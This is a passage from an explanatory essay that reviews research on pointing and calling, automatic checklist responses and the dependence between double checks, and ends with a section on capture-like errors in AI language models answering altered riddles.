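Sato's last experiment is the most realistic. Thirty working drivers drove a simulator of their usual line, and a controller told them by radio about a temporary 25 km/h speed limit between two stations ahead. Within that stretch they had to deal with an overrun at a platform, a signal that turned red in front of them and a report of a broken crossing barrier. Each time they started again, they had to remember the limit.

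One of the 15 drivers who used advance calling broke the limit, compared with four of the 13 who drove as usual. Sato had excluded two other drivers from the second group because they called out the limit unprompted. With so few drivers, chance could easily explain the difference between the groups (p = 0.15).

All four drivers who broke the limit in the comparison group had forgotten it. The one who broke it despite calling had repeated the controller's instruction correctly, but about 20 seconds later named a section that ended one station too soon. This driver kept calling out the wrong section and sped up at the end of it. If only forgetting counts as a failure, none of the 15 drivers who called failed, compared with four of the 13 in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). That comparison favors the method, though, because it leaves out the driver who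 called the wrong section, and repeating that section may have fixed it in the driver's memory.

### Why a laboratory rate is not an accident rate

Even the lower of the two error rates, 0.38 per 100, is far too high to describe real train driving. If a railway had one signal per kilometer of track, drivers who pointed and called at every signal would misread about 3,800 signals per million kilometers at that rate. Drivers who did neither would misread 23,800 at the higher rate of 2.38 per 100. According to Sato, Japanese railways had 0.53 accidents per million train-kilometers in the 2019 financial year.

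Part of the gap comes from the task. Participants had to respond as fast as they could to colors they could not predict, which produces many errors in a short time. A driver usually sees a signal from some distance and knows from the previous one roughly what to expect.

The rest of the gap exists because most errors do not lead to accidents. If a Japanese driver approaches a red signal without slowing down, an automatic system sounds a bell and can apply the brakes. Other people also catch errors. Soon after he began working alone as a conductor, Nishiue gave the departure signal a minute early because he had not called out the departure time. The driver noticed and did not leave. Nishiue writes that the same error could have caused a collision on a single-track line.

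The relative reduction of 84 per cent may not carry over either. It applies to errors that occur when someone has an object to point at and remembers to point. Suppose misread signals cause one in ten accidents on a railway. If pointing and calling prevented 84 per cent of those accidents and no others, the total would fall by about 8 per cent. The method would not prevent accidents caused by broken rails, and would probably prevent few caused by drivers forgetting a temporary speed limit between signals.

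The experimental figures also cannot show how well pointing and calling works after years of repetition. Participants do it because a researcher has just told them to, while a driver has to do it thousands of times with nobody watching.

### Evidence from the workplace

The New York subway should provide a good test, because it introduced pointing in 1996 specifically to stop conductors from opening doors outside a platform. The test would compare how often this happened per million stops before and after the change. Nishiue writes of "noticeable success in reducing errors" there but gives no numbers.

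A fall in the count alone would not prove that the rule caused it. The subway introduced the rule after a run of incidents, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one without any change in procedure. Conductors may also have taken more care because they knew that managers were worried about the doors. A stronger test would introduce the rule on some lines before others, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist.

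Surgeons have tried a similar practice in gallbladder operations. *Intraoperative Time-Out to Promote the Implementation of the Critical View of Safety* (2021) used videos of 343 procedures to assess a five-second pause. Before clipping or cutting the duct or artery that leads to the gallbladder, surgeons stopped to check that they had achieved the "critical view of safety", a set of anatomical criteria for identifying the two structures. They pointed out the criteria and named them to their assistant. The paper cites the Japanese work on pointing and calling as a reason for this step.

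The pause comes at a sensible transition point, because the surgeon can still look again before the cut but cannot undo it afterwards. Even if surgeons met the criteria more often with the pause, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to pointing and calling, because they also stopped for five seconds. Green and colleagues found that a forced wait half as long, without any gesture, reduced wrong-patient orders by 30 per cent. Videos can show whether surgeons achieved the view, but serious bile duct injuries are too rare for 343 operations to show whether the pause prevents them.

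If a surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct, the surgeon will not discover the error by pointing at the duct and naming it. But the assistant, who can see the same picture on the screen, has a chance to object, as Hori's fireman did.

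## Why pointing and calling works, and where it does not

Pointing and calling combines a look, an arm movement, a spoken word and a short delay, and any of these could explain the lower error rates in the laboratory. An employer who wants to shorten the practice or adapt it to a new job needs to know which parts reduce errors.

In 2007, Haga listed four proposed explanations for why pointing and calling works and noted that only one, the delay, had any experimental data behind it. *Correlation between “Pointing and Calling” method in manufacturing and degree of fatigue* (Sudo and Kiyohara, 2020) gives a similar list that adds memory.

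| Explanation | How it would help a driver at a signal | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Directed gaze | The finger leads the eyes to the signal and keeps them there | People look at the target more reliably, and make fewer errors as a result |
| Memory | Saying "proceed" keeps the word in mind until the driver acts | People remember what they called out better than what they read silently |
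| Several senses | The driver sees the light and also hears the word, so has more chances to notice a mismatch | Errors return when one of the senses is missing |
| Arousal | Moving and speaking make a drowsy driver more alert | Alertness rises, and errors fall with it |
| Delay | The gesture separates seeing from acting, which prevents a hasty response | An equally long wait without the gesture works as well |

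More than one of these could be true at once, which makes them hard to test separately.

### Directed gaze

Haga tested the first explanation with 20 students, who watched a row of seven boxes on a screen. A triangle or a square appeared for three-quarters of a second in one of the six outer boxes, and another figure appeared shortly afterwards in the middle box. The students clicked a mouse if the two figures matched. Half of them had to point at every figure, the other half had to keep still, and nobody was allowed to speak. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

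With pointing, the students' gaze reached the box containing the first figure on 95.7 per cent of trials, compared with 75.2 per cent without it. Their gaze also stayed there longer, for 0.45 seconds against 0.37. When it fell short of the box, it stopped an average of 0.72 boxes away instead of 1.25. Pointing clearly affected where the students looked, but it made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 97 per cent with pointing and 98 per cent without it.

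Haga had expected no difference in accuracy, because he had deliberately made the task easy enough to do without looking carefully. But he did expect pointing to help people notice a small surprise on the last trial, when the first figure was a triangle with a gap at its tip. Three of the ten pointers and two of the ten others noticed the gap. About eight pointers would have had to notice it for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, the pointers looked at the right box on nearly every trial, so most of those who missed the gap had probably looked straight at the triangle, which suggests that looking at something doesn't ensure that people notice its details.

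A dot-counting experiment gives another reason to doubt that pointing prevents errors by steadying the gaze. Participants who pointed at the dots as they counted made fewer errors than when they did not point, but only when the dots were far apart. A steadier gaze should help most when the dots are crowded together, because it is then hardest to look at one and not its neighbor. The researchers suggested that pointing helped people remember the position of each dot, which is harder when the dots are spread out.

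That result counts against the gaze explanation but doesn't rule it out. A fingertip may be too broad to single out one dot in a dense display, so pointing may not have steadied anyone's gaze there. Settling this would require recording eye movements in both kinds of display.

Mitobe and Higuchi (2016) did record eye movements and errors together, in *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*. They showed 16 people four drug names at a time and asked them to decide, as quickly and accurately as possible, whether a target name was among them. When people pointed, they looked at each name more often and for longer, but they made fewer errors only when the display contained exactly one name similar to the target. Mitobe and Higuchi think pointing helps only where errors are already fairly common, which would also fit Haga's easy task.

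The three experiments suggest that pointing reliably makes people look at an object, and that this sometimes prevents an error. Pointing should help most when people might fail to look or might confuse two things that look alike. But picking up the wrong one of two similar drugs is a description-similarity slip, whereas in a capture error the person may have seen everything correctly and still carry on with the usual routine.

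### Memory

Workers in industrial plants often point and call while reading an instruction, before they reach the equipment. *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* ("The effect of pointing and calling on memory performance"; Takahashi and Haga, Rikkyo University, 2003) describes an experiment on whether this helps them remember what to do. Sixteen students saw the name and model number of a device and a four-digit setting, such as a motor speed, on a screen for four seconds. They did an unrelated task for one or 30 seconds, then had to find the device among 16 that differed only in their model numbers and type in the setting.

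In half of the trials, the students pointed at the instruction and read it aloud. In the others, they kept their hands on their thighs and read it silently. They made significantly fewer errors when they pointed and called, but only because they got the setting wrong less often. The number of times they chose the wrong device did not fall significantly.

A worker who points at the instruction and reads it out may therefore be more likely to remember the right speed but no less likely to set it on the wrong motor. Setting the wrong motor is the error to expect from someone who works on a different motor the rest of the week. Takahashi and Haga concluded that choosing the right device needs a different kind of help. The worker could, for example, point and call again at the device itself and compare its label with the instruction.

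The students pointed and spoke in the same trials, so the experiment cannot show which of the two improved their memory. Some students' comments also suggested that the practice had interfered with memorizing.

Rehearsing the action itself may be more useful. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* describes an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues (2005) in which people pointed at a series of instructions, called them out and performed the action each one described. Performing the actions improved their memory of the instructions.

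Help with memory could be valuable because people quickly forget what they intended to do. Sato cites an experiment in which participants had to wait five seconds between noticing a signal to act and acting on it. They did not carry out about a quarter of the intended actions, and older people in a similar experiment did not carry out about half. A driver who calls out a speed limit at the platform still has to remember it after checking signals and bringing the train up to speed.

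### Several senses, arousal and delay

It is plausible that pointing and calling works by engaging several senses, but there is little direct evidence for this. In a 1996 experiment by Haga and colleagues, people who both pointed and called made fewer errors than people who did only one, as this explanation predicts. But two actions could also work better than one because they take longer or demand more attention. A better test would be to have people call out while wearing headphones that mask their own voice. If hearing the word matters, they should make more errors than people who can hear themselves.

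The five functions that Shigemori and colleagues tested in 2013 include faster eye movement and stronger memory. The same group had already developed training software for train drivers and conductors, with a task to demonstrate each function. In *Experience-based PC Learning System for Human Error Prevention by Point-and-Call Checks*, Shigemori, Sato and Masuda (2012) found that trainees were more convinced that the method works after using the software. That conviction may make drivers keep up the practice when nobody is watching, but it isn't evidence that they make fewer errors.

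Researchers have tested arousal by measuring blood flow in the brain. IEEE Pulse's *Finger-Pointing to Reduce Accidents* describes an experiment in which four men and one woman drove a simulator and checked traffic signals by reading silently, calling, pointing, or pointing and calling. Sensors on the forehead measured oxygen-carrying blood in the frontal lobe, an area associated with attention. The level rose most when the drivers both pointed and called.

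This is weak support for the arousal explanation. The brain has to work to move an arm and produce a word, so activity would rise during the gesture whether or not the driver became more alert. The experiment had only five participants and did not measure whether they made fewer errors. In a second experiment, five people either performed the practice or only imagined it while looking at traffic signs. Frontal activity rose by about the same amount in both cases, though activity in the visual area rose much more with the real gesture. A car driver could imagine pointing without taking a hand off the wheel, but according to IEEE Pulse, nobody has yet shown that either version prevents errors in real driving.

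The simplest explanation for why pointing and calling works is that it adds a delay, which is also the hardest explanation to rule out. The experiments on gaze and memory compared pointing with not pointing, but comparing it with waiting just as long and doing nothing would have been more revealing. A delay can help without any gesture, as the forced wait in the New York emergency departments showed.

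Some evidence suggests that pointing and calling can work even when people have little time to pause. In *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響* ("The effect of time pressure on the effectiveness of pointing and calling and on changes in behavior"), Kajita gave people a matching task with a time limit. Those who pointed and called made fewer errors, although their memory was no better. But the task involved some searching, and Kajita suspected that pointing had simply made the search easier, as a finger helps a reader keep their place on a page.

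### Bringing up the right rule

Better gaze, memory or alertness could prevent many kinds of error, but a capture error also involves competition between two routines. Shinohara and colleagues designed their experiment in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* around this competition. They tested whether pointing and calling helps the supervisory attentional system, the part of Norman and Shallice's model that can override a habit.

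Twenty people made two-way decisions about pairs of digits, each time using one of three rules. A cue just before the digits indicated which rule to apply. The rule stayed the same throughout one session but could change from trial to trial in the other. The researchers compared people's performance with and without pointing at the cue and calling it out.

When the rule kept changing, people responded significantly faster if they had pointed and called. This result is the most direct experimental link between pointing and calling and the theory of capture errors. To change rules, a person has to retrieve the new one and make it active in place of the one just used. The Saturday driver has to do something similar at the traffic lights, where "go straight on" must replace "turn right". In earlier experiments, people found it harder to switch tasks while repeating an irrelevant word, which suggests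 that they retrieve rules partly by talking to themselves. Saying the right word aloud might therefore help them switch.

Yet the participants did not make fewer errors. They got only 199 of 7,992 responses wrong (2.5 per cent), or about ten per person over the entire experiment, which left little room for improvement. The gain in speed is also open to doubt, because pointing and calling affected how long people spent preparing before the digits appeared. If they used that time to recall the rule, they may have done some of the work earlier rather than faster.

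The task also differed from a capture error. Participants had only just learned the competing rule in the laboratory, whereas a driver's habit builds up over hundreds of trips. A cue also indicated the correct rule on every trial, but the driver gets no such cue, because the traffic lights look the same on Saturday as on Monday. Faster retrieval of a rule doesn't help a driver who never tries to retrieve it. Pointing and calling could still help by making the driver stop and think at the junction, as Shinohara and colleagues expect it to do in familiar situations, but their experiment did not test this.

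### Time, fatigue and shortened gestures

Pointing at one cue is easy, and the participants in that experiment did not find that it raised their mental workload. But according to Shinohara and colleagues, Japanese firms have found that workers who have to point and call at many signals become very busy and tired, and may then make errors through haste. The researchers hoped to identify which part of the practice prevents errors so that firms could shorten the rest.

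Sudo and Kiyohara measured workers' fatigue at a pharmaceutical factory in Fukushima. Workers there point and call when they check the type and weight of each ingredient, read a tank's temperature and mixing speed, and check that nobody is standing where its hydraulic lid could crush them. Thirty workers followed their usual routine for ten days. After a five-day break, they pointed and called three times as often for another ten days. At the end of each day, they marked their fatigue on a 100-point scale.

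| Kind of fatigue | Usual routine | Three times as often | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 36.9 | 39.3 | 2.4 (0.3 to 4.7) |
| Mouth | 38.4 | 39.8 | 1.4 (−0.7 to 3.6) |
| Eyes | 43.0 | 45.9 | 2.9 (1.0 to 4.9) |
| Legs | 41.4 | 42.1 | 0.7 (−2.3 to 3.7) |
| Mental | 45.3 | 49.2 | 3.9 (1.7 to 6.0) |

The increases are small for such a large change in routine, and they may not all come from the gestures. No group of workers kept to the usual routine for the full period, so a general rise in tiredness during those weeks could have produced the same increases. Legs showed almost no change, which is some evidence against a general rise, since pointing does not involve walking.

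The workers made no recorded errors in either period, but this is very weak evidence about safety. The factory normally reports one or two accidents, five or six lesser incidents and about ten near misses a year, so fewer than one report would be expected in ten working days, however often people pointed. Sudo and Kiyohara recommend that companies drop a less important check when they add a new one, because workplaces tend to add checks without removing any.

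Mental fatigue rose the most, which seems to conflict with the idea that pointing and calling keeps people alert. The gesture might make someone more alert for a few seconds but still be tiring over a whole day. The evidence is mixed, as Sudo and Kiyohara also cite an earlier report that people felt less tired with the practice than without it.

When people run short of time, they may skip looking, which is the part that matters. In a second experiment, Kajita treated pointing, calling and looking as separate actions, and counted looking only when participants turned their faces squarely towards the text. Under time pressure, participants responded faster and probably hurried each action. They kept pointing throughout, though without paying much attention to it, but began to skip looking later in the task. Without time pressure, they skipped none of the three actions.

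This result shows the limits of Haga's finding that people look where they point. His students had a new figure to find on each trial and two seconds' rest afterwards, whereas Kajita's participants were working against a deadline and pointed without looking properly. A supervisor on a platform can easily see whether a conductor has pointed, which IEEE Pulse counts as an advantage of the method, but will find it much harder to tell whether the conductor has looked.

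### Training a habit and then breaking it

To test directly whether pointing and calling prevents capture errors, researchers would have to teach people a habit, ask them to depart from it, and compare those who point and call with those who don't. Suitable tasks already exist in a set of tests that Shigemori and colleagues developed in 2006 at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute to measure people's tendency to make six types of error.

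Two of the tests use the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a color printed in ink of a different color and have to name the ink. Someone who sees the word "red" in blue ink should answer "blue", which is difficult because reading is such a strong habit. One version relies on that habit alone. The other begins with training in which the word and the ink always match, so people can answer correctly just by reading the word. When the word and the ink later differ, people who keep reading the word answer incorrectly. That mistake is very close to a capture error, but the researchers built the tests to measure people's tendency to err, not to evaluate pointing and calling.

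Sato also describes a simulation of air traffic control by Loft and Remington (2010), in which participants had to handle aircraft at one altitude differently from the rest. The more ordinary aircraft they had handled, the more often they treated the exceptions as ordinary. A later study found that participants also made more of these errors when exceptions were rarer. Laboratory tasks with frequent exceptions may therefore make habits look easier to break than they are at work, where an exception may come once a month.

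Scullin and colleagues (2012) first taught people to respond in a special way to certain words, then told them to stop. People were more likely to respond by mistake if the words stood out against a red background. Pointing also draws attention to an object, so if that object triggers the habit, pointing and calling could strengthen the wrong response. The second experiment by Haga and colleagues suggests otherwise, since pointing and calling reduced wrong responses to a misleading signal, but people had not spent years obeying that signal.

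Sato's second arrow experiment, in which saying the exception aloud reduced errors, is the closest to the missing test. But the students did not point, and their habit was weak. The 160 practice trials included only 40 arrows, ten of them in the direction the students later had to ignore.

No published experiment appears to have combined a strongly trained habit with the full railway practice. The trained version of the Stroop task could be used to do this if people answered by pressing colored buttons. In the usual version they already say the color aloud, so calling it out would add nothing. One group would point at the word and name its ink before pressing, while another would wait silently for the same time. If both made equally few errors, the delay would be enough to explain the benefit. Both groups could be tested again after several weeks of daily practice, when pointing and calling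 would itself have become a habit.

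## How checks become automatic and when a second check helps

A check that nearly always passes can itself become a habit. Suppose crews leave the flaps in the wrong position once in 1,000 flights. A pilot who answers "set" without reading the indicator will still be right on the other 999, so he gets no sign that he has stopped checking. In Norman and Shallice's model, hearing "flaps" now triggers the reply "set", whether or not he has looked at the indicator.

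An article from the Flight Safety Foundation compares such a checklist to a "sing song", in which pilots follow the melody and stop attending to the words. This is much like a capture error, since a practised reply replaces the intended check, but it is harder to notice than a wrong turn. The Saturday driver realises the mistake on arriving at the office, while the pilot usually has a normal flight that gives no sign of the missed check.

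### Sixty flights with an observer

To study how checks fail in ordinary work, Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 routine flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight (Dismukes and Berman, 2010, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*). Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and of each other's actions), and 314 involved operating the aircraft.

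| What the crew did with the checklist | Times |
|---|---|
| Skipped the first sweep of the panels and used the checklist as a do-list | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or gave an incomplete or non-standard answer | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Did not call for the checklist | 13 |

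If a crew skips the sweep, challenge and response no longer gives them a second chance to catch an error. A pilot may answer without looking because he remembers setting the switch a few minutes earlier, though the memory may come from a previous flight. Or he may look at the switch and see what he expects to see. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe a pilot who glances over an air panel with six switches and two selectors. When his colleague reads out "Pressurization?", he looks at one selector and answers "Set".

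Berman could judge where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads. He would have missed a failure to check when a pilot faced the panel without reading it, and he may have wrongly counted one when a pilot read the panel out of the corner of his eye.

Crews, or others such as air traffic controllers, corrected only 18 per cent of the deviations. They corrected 35 per cent of deviations in operating the aircraft, 14 per cent in using checklists and 6 per cent in monitoring. When a pilot skipped a required verification, someone corrected it in only one of 113 cases. A skipped check leaves no visible trace, unlike a wrongly set switch, which others can notice later.

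The 18 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many deviations were trivial and some were sensible responses to other demands. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so Dismukes and Berman think crews deviated on well under 1 per cent of their opportunities. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of the deviations had no noticeable consequence. Earlier studies found that crews caught 36 per cent of errors on real flights and 63 per cent in a simulator. Those rates were probably higher in part because the researchers recorded fewer minor errors. In Dismukes and Berman's study, Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test how consistently he counted.

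But crews also failed to correct 30 of 62 errors in setting up the aircraft's systems, and such errors can be fatal. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators had attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

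Pilots can also come to rely on the device they are supposed to back up. As an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, one pilot has to call "1,000 feet to go" just before a chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often making it only after the chime had prompted them. The chime is so reliable that missing the call rarely matters. But if someone has programmed the autopilot wrongly, the aircraft may not level off and the chime may not sound, so a pilot who waits for the chime may get no reminder to check the altitude.

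### Twelve radiographers and one word

Toft and Mascie-Taylor argued in 2005 that people who constantly check things aloud with a colleague can fall into "involuntary automaticity", in which they believe they are concentrating but are paying only superficial attention. Heavy workloads, tight deadlines and stress are thought to make this more likely.

*Involuntary automaticity* (Toft and Gooderham, 2009) illustrates the idea with a radiotherapy patient whose treatment required a wedge, a device that weakens the beam. The database that controlled the machine had no entry for the wedge, so the console showed "OUT" instead of "IN". Two radiographers did a spoken double check at every session, but twelve radiographers, in various pairs, missed the word at 14 of the 15 sessions, and the patient received 2.5 times the prescribed dose.

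If each pair had an independent, 50% chance of noticing the word, it would go unnoticed in all 14 sessions about once in 16,000 cases. Either every pair was very unlikely to notice it or the pairs were not independent. The people changed from session to session, but they checked the same display in the same way. Later pairs may also have taken the earlier sessions as evidence that the set-up was right.

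Involuntary automaticity is a plausible explanation, but Toft and Gooderham argue for it without testing it. Nobody measured the radiographers' attention, and a display on which one short word marks a dangerous difference could produce the same misses in people who were trying hard. Toft and Gooderham focus mainly on the legal consequences. They think staff who had warned their managers about such working conditions could cite involuntary automaticity as a defense against negligence, since only the managers could have changed the conditions.

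Some experimental evidence supports the idea that routine weakens a check. Barshi and Healy (1993), in *Checklist Procedures and the Cost of Automaticity*, had people look for errors in sets of multiplication problems, as a stand-in for a checklist. People found significantly more errors when the order of the problems changed from set to set than when it stayed the same. They also found more when the researchers added alerts meant to interrupt the routine.

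Yet familiarity can also help. Levy and Begin found that proofreaders detected errors faster and more accurately in texts they already knew. A proofreader who knows a text knows what the next word should be, so a wrong one stands out. Memorizing a checklist lets a pilot predict the next item, but he still has to look at the switch to know whether it is in the right position.

Computer warnings and the prompts people use to approve an AI agent's actions may lose their effect in a similar way. The evidence from the hospital trials is mixed. The block on warfarin orders became less effective over time, though not necessarily because clinicians had stopped reading the warning. The forced pause in New York largely kept its effect, perhaps because clinicians could not shorten it by clicking faster. A pause can also be too long. Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) found in *Now Check Your Input* that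 brief lockouts encourage people to check their entries, while longer ones encourage them to switch to another task.

### One checker or two

Organizations often respond to a missed check by adding another. Safety specialists recommend an independent double check, in which the second checker does not know what the first one found. Double checks in railway workshops are not always independent. An inspector who tests whether a bolt is tight may see the previous inspector's chalk mark, and some forms put the boxes for the two checks side by side.

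Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, compared different kinds of double check at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. Students searched 12 screens for four Japanese characters and clicked each one they found. Half the screens had 12 targets among 160 characters, including 48 that looked similar to the targets, and the other half had no targets.

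One group searched the screens once. In the other groups, either the same student searched twice or two students searched once each. The second search started either with the earlier marks still showing in red or with a clean screen. A target counted as missed only if both searches missed it. The researchers analyzed results from 183 students.

Students missed fewer targets with every kind of double check than with a single search. The least effective kind was one student searching twice with the marks showing. These students missed significantly more targets than either pairs who could see the marks or students who searched twice with a clean screen. Theirs was also the only second search that was significantly faster than a single search. With a clean screen, one student searching twice did about as well as two students, but each group had only about 30 students or pairs, so a modest advantage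 for two people could have gone undetected.

Masuda and colleagues could not tell why the marks did harm. People may put in less effort when they see that someone has already done the work, or the red marks may draw their eyes to places that need no further checking. The students who searched twice had no colleague to rely on, so relying on someone else cannot be the whole explanation.

Independent checking also has drawbacks. The second search takes longer, and someone has to compare the two sets of results, which can introduce new errors. In the experiment, software made the comparison. In a hospital study discussed by Masuda and colleagues, White and colleagues (2010) rewrote a chemotherapy checklist to keep the double check independent and found no improvement in the errors this change was meant to catch. But the new checklist also differed in other ways, so the study could not isolate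 the effect of independence.

The finding that one person checking twice can do as well as two people may not hold for capture errors. Someone who misses a character on a crowded screen probably missed it partly by chance and may well see it the next time. But a capture error comes from a habit, and the same person brings that habit to the second check. A colleague is more likely to catch the error, unless they share the habit.

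### The arithmetic of a second check

Engineers who assess nuclear plant safety use the term dependence for how much more likely a second check is to miss an error because the first one missed it. The 2005 crash of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 is a likely example. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots overlooked it in their preflight preparations, the before start checklist and the after take-off checklist. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

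The usual formulas for dependence come from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 manual, Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that they are all versions of one equation. Let *N* be the share of errors that the second check would miss on its own, and *a* the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. When the first check has missed an error, the probability *P* that the second will miss it too is

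*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*

One interpretation is that in a share *a* of cases, whatever made the first check fail always makes the second fail too. In the rest, the second check misses errors at its usual rate.

Suppose workers make one slip in every 100 actions and each check alone would miss 5 per cent of slips (*N* = 0.05). In 100,000 actions they will make 1,000 slips, and the first check will miss 50. The number of those 50 that the second check also misses depends on *a*.

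| Dependence | *a* | Share missed by the second check | With *N* = 0.05 | Uncaught slips per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *N* | 5% | 2.5 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 9.75% | 4.9 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 18.6% | 9.3 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *N*)/2 | 52.5% | 26 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50 |

At high dependence, a more careful second checker hardly helps. If that checker, working alone, would miss 1 per cent of slips instead of 5, the number of uncaught slips falls from about 26 to 25. Keeping the checker who misses 5 per cent but reducing dependence from high to moderate lowers the number to about nine.

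A second check can do harm if each checker relies on the other. Suppose both become less careful, and each would miss 10 per cent of slips when working alone. At high dependence, 55 of 1,000 slips get through, more than the 50 that one careful checker would have missed.

These figures show how much dependence can matter, but they do not predict results in a real workplace. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of *a* and recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than 40 years. The 5 per cent miss rate is also only an illustration, and it may be optimistic for a cockpit, where Berman saw crews leave almost half of their set-up errors uncorrected, although checklists did not cover all of the settings involved.

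Yang and Park have begun to estimate *a* from experiments in which students started up a simulated nuclear reactor. For eight pairs of steps, they estimated how far failing at one step made failure at a later one more likely, and got values from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, in which only one or two students failed at both steps. Every listed pair had at least one such double failure, which favors high values. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a different model, in which analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

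### Making a check harder to do by rote

Dismukes and Berman, like Degani and Wiener, favor specific replies. For example, pilots checking the cabin pressure after take-off could read out the pressure difference, such as "2.0", instead of answering "checked". This should work better for a reading that changes from flight to flight than for the flap setting that Spanair's first officer recited at Madrid.

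Dismukes and Berman also suggest splitting items that cover several controls. At one airline, pilots were supposed to look at both the hydraulic gauges and the pump switches before giving a single answer, but some looked only at the switches. Splitting items makes the list longer, which gives pilots more chances to skip a line. Dismukes and Berman did not test either suggestion.

Barshi and Healy's results suggest changing the order of the items from time to time. In a cockpit, this would conflict with Degani and Wiener's advice to follow the layout of the panels. Changing the order may suit work such as checking a stack of similar forms, where no order is more natural than another.

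Supervisors could also plant errors so that checks find a problem more often. Dismukes and Berman propose that during training an instructor should secretly ask one pilot to make an error that the other ought to catch. This would give pilots feedback they rarely get on a real flight. Outside training, an organization would need a safe way to remove any planted errors the checkers missed. Checkers might also learn to recognize planted errors.

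Planted errors would also let an organization measure how well its checks work. If a checker misses five out of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. By giving the same errors to two checkers, the organization could estimate their dependence from the equation above, rearranged as *a* = (*P* − *N*)/(1 − *N*). Suppose the second checker misses 5 per cent of errors when working alone, but misses six of the ten that got past the first checker. Then *a* is (0.60 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.58, slightly above the handbook's "high" level.

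Fewer checks can catch more errors when the extra ones repeat the same work. Masuda and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Shimakura and Tanaka in which several people checked printed envelopes for the same errors. Groups of three or more caught a smaller share of the errors than groups of two. In a bottle-sorting task where each person checked something different, such as the label or the size, more checkers caught more errors. Shimakura and Tanaka did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. But in a later proofreading experiment by Shigemori, people made less effort when they knew they were one of three checkers, whether they came first, second or third.

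This suggests giving a second checker a different job from the first. Shimadate and colleagues, whom Masuda and colleagues also cite, studied the checking of engineering drawings and found that two people caught more errors when each looked for different kinds than when both looked for everything. For the radiotherapy patient, measuring the beam itself would have been more useful than reading the console again, because it would not have depended on anyone noticing the word "OUT".

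One person can also use a different method for the second check. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues asked 16 people to recheck their own readings of 12 heart traces, half with a checklist of key features and half with only a general prompt to be analytical. The participants corrected an average of 0.27 errors per trace with the checklist and 0.04 with the prompt. Eye tracking showed that they also examined the key features more closely with the checklist. The study was small. Interpreting a heart trace also takes more thought than confirming a switch, so a checklist used for routine work might lose this advantage over time.

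Yang and Park's early results suggest that not every change of method reduces dependence. They estimated that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two steps used different parts of the display, but about 28 points higher when the steps involved different kinds of mental work. They suspect that steps of different kinds, such as a diagnosis and the action based on it, often belong to one continuous task.

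A new checker also has to be willing to speak up. On Berman's flights, monitoring captains caught 28 per cent of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught only 12 per cent of the captain's. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them, and Berman could not tell which. In earlier simulator studies, pilots of either rank most often said they had kept quiet because the error seemed too minor to mention. Some captains tell the first officer before take-off that they expect to make errors and want to hear about them.

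## Capture-like errors in AI agents

AI agents make errors much like the Saturday driver's, although they don't get tired or think about a phone call at the junction. Most agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent can acquire routines in two ways. Famous riddles and common facts appear many times in the text used to train the model. During a job, the agent also keeps a record of its earlier steps and tends to repeat them. Either kind of routine can displace the response the current task requires.

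### A test based on behavior

Identifying a slip requires knowing what the person intended. People can usually report their intentions, but nobody can yet determine an AI model's intention with confidence, if it has one at all. A test for AI systems should therefore use only behavior. An error is capture-like if the system gives a response that fits a familiar pattern despite having an instruction or observation that called for a different response, but uses the same information correctly when the familiar pattern is absent.

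The last condition separates capture-like errors from inability. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes one way to check it. The researchers made small changes to well-known puzzles to create 97 versions with obvious answers, then had AI models rewrite each version in a new setting with the same logic. If a model solves the rewritten puzzle but not the version that resembles the well-known one, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording has probably misled it.

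### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that counting the days gives the answer. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and put every riddle ten times to each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

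| Who answered | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine AI models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

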